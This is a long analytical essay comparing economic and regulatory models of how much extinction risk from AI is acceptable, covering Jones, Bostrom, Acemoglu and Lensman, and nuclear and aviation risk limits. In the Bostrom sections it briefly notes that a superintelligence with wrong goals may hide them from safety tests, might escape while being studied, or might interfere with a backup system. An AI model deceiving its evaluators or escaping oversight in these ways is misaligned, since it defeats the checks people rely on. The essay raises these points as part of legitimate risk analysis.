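Future people enter Jones's models only through the discount rate, which combines population growth and the planner's impatience. Jones lowers this rate until a year in the distant future counts for almost as much as this one. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a singularity then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. Most people would expect this from an impersonal view, because extinction now destroys more of what the planner values.

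But if AI also halves mortality, the cut-off rises from 30 to 91 percent. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows faster forever. With so little discounting, the extra people outweigh almost everything else. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. The medical advance is the same in both examples, so most of the difference comes from how the population grows.

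harsimony objects that an AI able to double lifespans could presumably change the birth rate as well, and tries several ways of valuing a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk when every additional person counts equally. When additional people count for less and less as the population grows, the figure is 36 percent in one version and 8 percent in another. Caring about future generations does not by itself tell a planner whether to be cautious. The planner also has to decide whether a world with twice as many people is twice as good.

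Readers who hold a person-affecting view can set this problem aside, because the baseline figures also fit a single living person who discounts her future by 1 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. She would accept an existential risk of about 29 percent in exchange for fast growth and a doubled lifespan.

Another limitation Jones points out is that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would think the second much worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower cut-offs.

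### Why rich and poor should disagree

The value of a year of life rises with consumption, so people with different incomes should accept different levels of risk from AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If AI brings growth of 10 percent, the poorer person should want to switch it on at any annual risk below 4 percent, and the richer person only if the risk is below about 0.8 percent. Jones concludes that poor people, and people in poor countries, would be more willing to gamble for a much higher standard of living.

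If that is right, a planner in California who uses American values is too cautious on behalf of people in Malawi. But the formula can't be used to work out how much risk the poorest people would accept. When consumption is below about 29 percent of the American level, the formula makes a year of life worth less than a year's consumption, which makes no sense, since people would give up all their consumption to go on living.

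The argument also requires everyone to share proportionally in the growth. If the owners of AI companies kept most of the gains, poor people would take the same risk of extinction for much less in return, so they would have more reason than the rich to object.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In Jones's model, a single planner controls AI for the whole world, so no company or country can continue after the planner stops, and nobody can profit from AI while leaving others to bear the danger. The planner can also switch off a very powerful AI whenever the balance of risks and benefits changes, and keep all the wealth it produced. Both assumptions make stopping look easier than it would be.

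The first model also holds the annual risk constant. If stronger systems are more dangerous, a planner who began with a low risk should stop earlier than the table suggests. If most of the danger comes from a single transition to superintelligence, the second model's one-time risk is a better description, and there is little reason to stop after the transition. Society might still face several such gambles, and harsimony warns that repeatedly applying a rule that accepts very high risks leads to ruin. A society that takes a 30 percent risk of extinction five times has a 17 percent chance of surviving.

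Houlden changed two other assumptions. In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is switched off, so the planner has to choose between dangerous growth and none. Houlden let consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI and spread the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent annual growth from AI and a 1 percent annual risk, these changes cut the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15, and the total risk of extinction from about 31 percent to 14. The result in which Jones's planner accepts the most risk therefore depends heavily on an assumption that few economists would defend. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner stops within a few years even under Jones's original assumptions.

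He also let the planner pause before switching the AI on, so that safety research could lower the risk. In his examples, AI brings growth of 30 percent a year, and a six-month pause cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause was worthwhile only with low curvature, and only if the planner discounted the future slowly or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent. In the other cases the delay to growth outweighed the added safety, and the pause lowered that value by around 0.4 percent.

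When Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, and assumed that the risk fell by 10 percent for each year of waiting, the best pause was 5 years in one case and 13 in another. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these last results. The corrected code shows that pausing is worthwhile in cases the original had missed. He cautions against taking any of the numbers literally. They depend most on how quickly waiting makes AI safer, and he assumes that rate.

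### Paying to make AI safer

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build AI and asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk. He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those infected. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount to give up for Covid.

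The value of a statistical life gives a second benchmark. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, or roughly 12 percent of GDP a year if spread over a decade. The calculation counts only people alive today, and it applies to selfish voters as well as those who worry about distant generations.

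In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy in his model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little. If the planner also gives some weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the average rises to 18.4 percent.

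These recommendations, from a version dated March 2025, are hard to reconcile with Jones's own inputs. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and, in the main example, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth only $25,000 per person. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of ten years of spending as if it were one year's. If so, the best amount to spend in the main example would be zero.

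The basic case for spending holds despite this problem, because it depends on simpler arithmetic. Devoting 1 percent of GDP a year to safety for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person. That is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. If the risk is 10 percent, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. Jones has no data on whether safety research can do that, so he assumes a range of values and finds that the case for spending depends on them.

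### When a mistake is hard to undo

Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is, but a real government would have to learn this as it went along. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this problem. In the model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

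A sector should adopt the technology once this year's gain in output is larger than the expected loss. That loss is the probability that the disaster strikes this year, times the probability that the sector cannot switch back, times the damage that would follow. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more sectors can safely adopt the technology. In one example, the initial probability that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8 percent.

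The best path is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. Adoption across all sectors should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

Faster growth leads to slower adoption for two reasons. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. And when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. The result holds only when the damage from a disaster in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Private firms adopt too early in either case, because they do not bear all the damage from a disaster. The paper suggests higher taxes on use in the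 more dangerous sectors, or a temporary ban in those where the technology could do the most harm.

This may not apply to existential risk. In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology, though the paper accepts that early use in a few sectors might teach more. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* starts from the same concern about irreversible harm but recommends small experiments that reveal problems early instead of a pause. That is good advice for AI in schools or banks, where a failed trial harms a limited number of people, but the harm from a trial of a system that might escape human control has no such limit.

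Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety when the technology keeps changing. Twenty such years would be strong evidence about the systems people had used, but much weaker evidence about a far more capable one released in the twenty-first year. Slow adoption alone would not prevent every catastrophe, because an AI company could cause one while training or testing a model, before any other part of the economy had adopted it.

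### The objection to growth itself

All of these models treat growth as a benefit that comes with some danger. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the pursuit of growth is one cause of the danger. They are post-growth economists, who think that rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They argue that companies competing for profit and speed have too little reason to be careful, and that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth may end up pursuing growth at humanity's expense.

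In Jones's terms, the objection is that a society cannot choose growth, g, without affecting risk, δ. Suppose a cautious economy would get 5 percent growth from AI with an annual risk of 0.5 percent, while an economy racing for growth would get 10 percent with a risk of 2 percent. Racing lowers the ratio of growth to risk from 10 to 5. If a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption, Jones's planner would run the AI in the cautious economy, where the ratio is above 6, but would not start it in the racing one.

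O'Neill and colleagues argue for this link but do not measure it, and part of their argument is weak. A company can want to grow without training its AI to want growth, just as a profitable hospital can employ doctors who care about patients. Their point about competition is stronger, but capitalism is not the only source of competition. Two governments that did not care about GDP could still race to build AI for military reasons.

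They would replace the goal of maximising output with satisficing, which means meeting several needs adequately without pushing any of them to an extreme. They propose caps on the energy or computing power AI may use, and they favour tools built for a specific problem over agents that act on their own. One of their examples is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures and has already sped up research in biology.

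Post-growth advocates are closer to Jones on the value of growth than they might seem. They hold that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and a planner with γ of 2 or more would largely agree. Neither would take a serious risk of extinction to make rich countries richer. Longer lives are harder for post-growth advocates to dismiss, because an extra decade of healthy life meets a need that no rich country has satisfied. If tools like AlphaFold can deliver most of that decade, the best argument for building more dangerous systems no longer holds. If only highly autonomous AI can deliver it, both poor and rich people would lose many years of life by giving up such AI.

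## How long to wait

Jones's stopping rule determines when a planner should switch off a dangerous AI. In his February 2026 working paper comparing superintelligence to risky surgery, Bostrom asks when to switch a superintelligence on. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a longer wait means that more people die who could have been saved.

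### An operation on everyone

The patient in Bostrom's analogy has advanced heart disease. He can put off the operation until a better surgeon is available, but each day of waiting brings a small and growing risk of death.

Bostrom begins with a simpler choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

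(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the 1,400 would become 60 and the limit would fall to 33 percent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

Bostrom told a reader he means only that life expectancy rises at any risk up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. The figure also depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the next one. When he lets extra years lose value at a rate taken from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the limit falls only to 93 percent. Discounting lowers it further. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, 1,400 years of life expectancy count as 33 and the ordinary 40 years as 18, so the limit falls to 44 percent.

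### Choosing a date

A real planner could also launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. Bostrom supposes that a launch today would carry a risk of p₀, and that this risk falls at a constant rate r. People die at a rate m₀ before launch (2.5 percent a year, to match the 40 years) and at the much lower rate m₁ afterwards. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

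The planner should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this threshold is about 19 percent. So if the risk of launching today were 10 percent, the AI Impacts median, the planner should launch at once. If research halved the risk every year, the threshold would be 3.4 percent, and a planner starting from the same 10 percent risk should wait about a year and a half.

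| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits are in the rows where safety research is slow but still useful. The planner soon has little left to gain from waiting if the research is very fast. If it achieves almost nothing, waiting hardly makes the launch safer, and people die during the delay.

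Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. The next table keeps the yearly fall in risk at 10 percent, and each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Now | 6.7 years |
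| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the danger is near and the centuries people hope to gain are far away. A better life after launch shortens it because each year of delay is a year spent in worse conditions. In the bottom row, Bostrom's "optimal" launch date still carries an extinction risk of 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

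### What keeps the waits short

These results depend heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the eight-month wait in the basic version becomes almost 11 years. People with little time left have more reason to hurry. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four years for someone who expects to live another 60. Someone with ten years left should want to launch immediately at any risk below 48 percent.

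Bostrom accepts that groups have conflicting interests in when to launch. The old, the sick and people with poor or miserable lives gain from an early launch, and a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should move sooner. One objection is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, which would favour the young, who have more to lose. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

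Medical progress that didn't depend on superintelligence would make waiting less dangerous. If people became confident that it would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does today. Bostrom thinks such large gains are unlikely to come quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take time. Some readers complained that he tests this possibility only as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. The complaint is fair, since most of his tables assume that people keep dying at today's rate until superintelligence is launched.

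### Pausing near the end

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study it in confinement and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, that system is five years away and the risk falls by 10 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 10 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

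If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause after the system arrives lasts three and a half months, by which time the risk is about 8 percent. If the planner could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come four years earlier, with a risk of about 10 percent.

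Following only half of the advice, by building quickly but not pausing, would be dangerous. A company that did this would launch at a risk of 20 percent, compared with 12 percent if it had taken the full five years to build the system and not paused. The advice also relies on the assumptions that safety progresses at certain rates and that all the danger comes at launch. If the system could escape while researchers were studying it, building it early would be riskier than in the model.

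The planner could also use tests to decide when to launch instead of choosing a date in advance. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. The planner does not know the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 percent to 11.5. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results let the planner launch sooner.

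These gains depend on tests giving accurate results. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals may understand its situation well enough to hide them, and he points to growing evidence of such awareness in present systems. Tests would then be least reliable for the most dangerous systems.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one. Work could move to secret projects or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended, or a temporary halt could become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only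 a few months. A worldwide prohibition could last much longer but would need tight enforcement, which has its own dangers. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures are, so his list shows that the design of a pause matters but not that pausing is usually a mistake.

### Counting future generations

All these calculations take a person-affecting view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took an impersonal view, on which even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. If humanity survives, it might support good lives for an immense period. If that period is a billion years and every year is equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of ten million years. Häggström quotes a later paper in which Bostrom makes a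 similar point, that cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

Many people reject this way of reasoning. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a forum essay, traces the argument for delay to *Astronomical Waste* and objects to judging AI by a standard that people do not apply to housing, medicine or war.

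One calculation shows how much the choice of view matters. Let p(t) be the risk of launching at time t, and let h be the yearly chance of being lost before then. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

(1 − p(t)) × e^(−ht)

This is highest when −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = h. The left side is the percentage by which another year of safety research raises the chance of a successful launch. The planner should wait while that gain is larger than h. Bostrom notes that Binder used a similar condition in 2021, weighing the danger of launching superintelligence against other risks that build up during the delay.

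Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls continuously at a rate of 10 percent a year. At first it drops by two percentage points a year, which raises the 80 percent chance of success by a relative 2.5 percent. A person whose own risk of death is 2.5 percent a year gains nothing by waiting, so the best time to launch is now. For a civilisation with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of being destroyed by something else, the best wait is about 30 years, until the risk has fallen to 1 percent. At today's rate, about 1.9 billion people would die in those 30 years. An impersonal planner would consider those deaths terrible but would still accept them to protect every later generation.

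This toy calculation ignores the value of life before launch. Bostrom's fuller formula, which includes it, gives the eight-month wait in the first table for nearly the same inputs. The death rate he uses, 2.5 percent a year, affects the result more. It gives the right average lifespan, but real death rates start low and climb with age. With about eight billion people alive, 170,000 deaths a day come to only 0.8 percent a year. If h is 0.8 percent, the best wait in the toy calculation is about ten years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because today's population will die at a faster rate as it ages. But even a planner who cares only about existing people may have reason to wait for years.

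Concern for future generations can change the answer even when it is weaker than *Astronomical Waste* implies. One reader of the 2026 paper tested the case where people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In Bostrom's basic version, with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, they could wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 percent to 6 percent.

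Someone who takes an impersonal view can still favour speed if other threats are serious enough. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligence could protect people from threats such as engineered diseases. It concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, and to raise it otherwise. In the toy calculation, raising the yearly hazard from 0.1 percent to 1 percent shortens the best wait from 30 years to eight.

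### Whether faster growth could be safer

These calculations treat the outside danger as fixed, but growth may change it. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when people can build weapons that could destroy civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they value survival more highly, as in Jones's models, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period.

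For example, a dangerous period of 50 years with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent carries a total risk of about 9.5 percent. If growth were twice as fast and the period lasted 25 years, the total would fall to about 7 percent even if the yearly risk rose to 0.3 percent. But if the faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, the total would be almost 12 percent.

The argument therefore fails when speed itself adds enough danger. It also fails when the danger comes from each new technology rather than each year of exposure, because faster growth then only leaves less time to prepare. Greater wealth does not help if governments fail to spend it on protection, or if no amount of spending would make the world safe. The argument is strongest for growth from ordinary sources, such as better farming or cheaper energy, and much weaker for growth from building ever more capable AI, which is also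 the source of the danger.

### Objections to the surgery analogy

Bostrom's decision to count only existing people drew the most criticism. One commenter pointed out that every earlier generation was dying too. By the same reasoning, each of them should have gambled humanity's future on even a slim hope of immortality, and one of those gambles would probably have ended in extinction. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. That is true, but giving future people even a little weight was enough to lengthen the wait from eight months to 11 years.

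Bostrom warns that his paper supports no particular policy, but Häggström does not think the disclaimers are enough. Bostrom chose to publish the person-affecting analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. Policymakers may read the results as advice, and a slogan like "swift to harbor" is easier to remember than the warning.

Another complaint is that the models count years of good life and ignore most of what people want. A commenter noted that parents want their children to have happy lives. Bostrom agreed that this favours a later launch, but said that people also want happy lives for their own parents, which favours an earlier one. In the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only concern for people who are alive now. People alive today also have hopes for grandchildren who have not been born, and concern for the elderly does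 not offset those hopes. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

The models also don't account for how deaths are distributed. A reader imagined killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Under the simple go/no-go rule, this plan is as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives that long. Yet almost everyone would find the plan horrifying, even though it would leave some survivors to continue humanity. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the plan would produce extremely unequal outcomes. His answer explains why the plan seems worse than the gamble, but it does not show that the gamble is acceptable.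 Others asked why the models assume that everyone would receive the longer life.

Finally, surgeons ask for consent, and Häggström criticises Bostrom for writing nothing about it. When a commenter made the related point that the analysis leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient, Bostrom replied that studying the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. That is a reasonable defence of the calculations, but it doesn't rescue the analogy. A heart patient can refuse an operation without affecting other patients, whereas a single launch date applies to both the 80-year-old who wants to hurry and the 20-year-old who would rather wait. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

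## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

In Jones's and Bostrom's models, a large enough benefit can justify almost any danger. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works often instead set a maximum level of risk in advance, and anything that exceeds it may not operate, however useful it would be.

Benefits still matter when regulators set a risk limit, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out. But once the limit is in force, an owner cannot argue that a particular plant is valuable enough to exceed it. A company that has already paid for a project has strong reasons to judge its risks acceptable, and a limit set beforehand makes that harder to do.

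### Where the numbers come from

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides industrial risks into three bands. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable. Risks below a lower limit are "broadly acceptable", and operators need not pay to reduce them further. Between the two limits, operators must keep cutting the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE calls these middle risks tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of some benefit and expect them to fall.

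HSE took its numbers from risks that people already ran. The highest yearly risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers. People demand much more protection from dangers that others impose on them, and HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year. That was also the average risk of dying in a road accident. The lower limit, 1 in a million, is about the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how anyone behaves.

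Michael Barnes, who led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because those stations could meet it, and kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general. The limits therefore reflect engineering capability as well as the level of risk people will accept.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals relative to other risks. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit would be 1 in 2 million. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer. These goals never became a regulation, but they influenced which safety improvements the NRC required.

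*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers failures that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Each such failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

The one-in-a-billion limit for each catastrophic failure in an aircraft goes back to Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a target of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all such faults combined. Checking the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

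The FAA also requires manufacturers to design aircraft so that no single failure causes a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. An estimate of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Many deaths at once

Regulators also limit societal risk, the chance of a disaster that kills many people at once. HSE looked at two British examples. Safety improvements at industrial sites on Canvey Island had cut the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from floods, required the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000. HSE concluded that a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was the most Britain would tolerate for a major disaster, and that 1 in 5,000 was a better aim.

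These limits apply to the chance that a disaster happens at all, not the chance that it kills a particular person, which is why they look looser than 1 in 10,000. In a country of 57 million people, a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,500 adds only about 1 in 190 million to the average person's yearly risk of dying.

A Dutch rule for nuclear plants shows more clearly how limits tighten as the death toll rises. Koessler and colleagues report that it permits a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold. If regulators cared only about the average number of deaths, a tenfold cut would be enough.

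One reason for the extra strictness is that large accidents do damage beyond the deaths. HSE mentions land and buildings left unusable by a nuclear disaster, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds the public reaction to major disasters and to threats that people do not understand. Koessler and colleagues also recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to rebuild. Jones's planner makes no allowance for this.

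Regulators' limits on the risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by up to a factor of 100,000. The acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

### A 10 percent chance of extinction

Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next decade, slightly below Hubinger's estimate. Because extinction kills everyone, each person would also have a 10 percent chance of dying from it. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 percent a year.

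| British benchmark | Yearly risk of death | How many times higher 1 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Benchmark for new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | 10,000 |

HSE puts the yearly risk of death at 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks solo for five hours every weekend. In its figures, a 40-year-old man had a 1 in 600 chance of dying from any cause within a year. An added risk of 1 percent would be six times as large as all his other risks combined.

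The British limit for the public amounts to a risk of about 0.1 percent over a decade, so a 1 percent chance of extinction spread over a century would be right at the limit. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1 percent or more, though they gave no dates. Many researchers who sound fairly relaxed about AI may therefore be describing a risk that Britain would not tolerate from a chemical plant.

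Limits for mass deaths would be stricter still, but regulators designed them for accidents, and they become absurd when applied to extinction. For eight billion deaths, the Dutch formula would permit a yearly probability of about 1 in 64 billion trillion. That is far below the chance of a giant asteroid strike, and no developer could show that a system met it.

Some limits proposed for AI are far looser than the British ones. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1 percent a month would let one company run a risk of about 11 percent a year, more than 1,000 times the British limit. HSE warned that when any reactor in a programme could cause a disaster, the risk from the whole programme matters. If five companies each reached the cap and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 45 percent a year. The cap is strict only compared with the group's 75 percent estimate for development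 at full speed.

Supporters of faster progress can object that power stations are the wrong comparison, because AI might double people's lifespans and a reactor would not. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a one-time existential risk of about 29 percent for that benefit. If the benefit is real, it is a reason to set a looser limit for AI, but a government would still have to state that limit and defend it to the people exposed to the risk.

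### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues, who work on AI policy, propose using risk thresholds for frontier models. A threshold combines a harm with a probability, though they do not suggest a number. It might forbid a company to release a model that raised the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by more than a stated amount. The company would estimate the risk before release, add safeguards if the estimate was too high, and estimate again.

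The main obstacle to setting a fixed limit is estimating the risk. The danger of a biological attack depends on whether the model can give working instructions for making a weapon, how many people want to use them, whether those people succeed, and how well society responds. The company can test what the model can do, but it knows much less about terrorist groups. Intelligence agencies know more about these groups than the company does, but they have less knowledge of the model. Past incidents provide little data on any of these factors.

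Even ordinary software is hard to certify to very low failure rates. In 1992 HSE explained that engineers could not test every combination of inputs to a reactor's safety software. They could justify claiming no better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so modern British plants also needed a simple backup that did not depend on software. Frontier AI is far more complex than those programs, and a backup gives less protection if the system might learn to interfere with it.

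Capability thresholds avoid part of this problem because tests of what a model can do are more reliable than estimates of the harm it will cause. Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold to help set each capability threshold. Suppose society accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a successful attack, and experts expect two groups to try each year. Extra safeguards should then apply to any model that would otherwise raise each group's chance of success above about 1 in 2,000.

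Without that step, nobody knows how much risk a capability threshold permits. A company with thresholds for hacking and biology could accept far more danger from one than from the other. It could also needlessly restrict a model that could in theory cause great harm but that few people would be able to misuse. Koessler and colleagues consider the computing power used in training an even rougher guide to danger, useful only for picking out models that deserve closer examination.

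Some proposals would use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to settle them automatically, because a company that needs a low estimate can usually find assumptions that produce one. One remedy is to have a different assessor judge each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final estimate.

Companies have been slow to put numbers on the risk they accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's policy at 0 percent on this point, because the policy referred only to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds are still the usual substitute for limits on risk. It also finds that many developers measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a baseline, but use different baselines.

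The result can depend on the baseline. If each company compares its new model with an equally dangerous one from a competitor, each can report almost no added risk, even as the total risk grows. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone would have to divide it among the companies, as the Concorde officials divided their limit among possible failures.

### Precaution and the worst case

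Two older rules do not require anyone to estimate a probability. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Stronger versions require developers to show that a technology is safe before they proceed. The Future of Life Institute applies the same reasoning in its proposal to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety.

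The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building superintelligence is extinction, and the worst result of waiting is more decades of ordinary disease, maximin favours waiting, whether the chance of extinction is 10 percent or one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

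Even for nuclear reactors, HSE thought it unreasonable to make designers prove that a plant could survive every imaginable event, such as the impact of a large meteorite. Designers did have to protect a modern plant against any earthquake with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or more.

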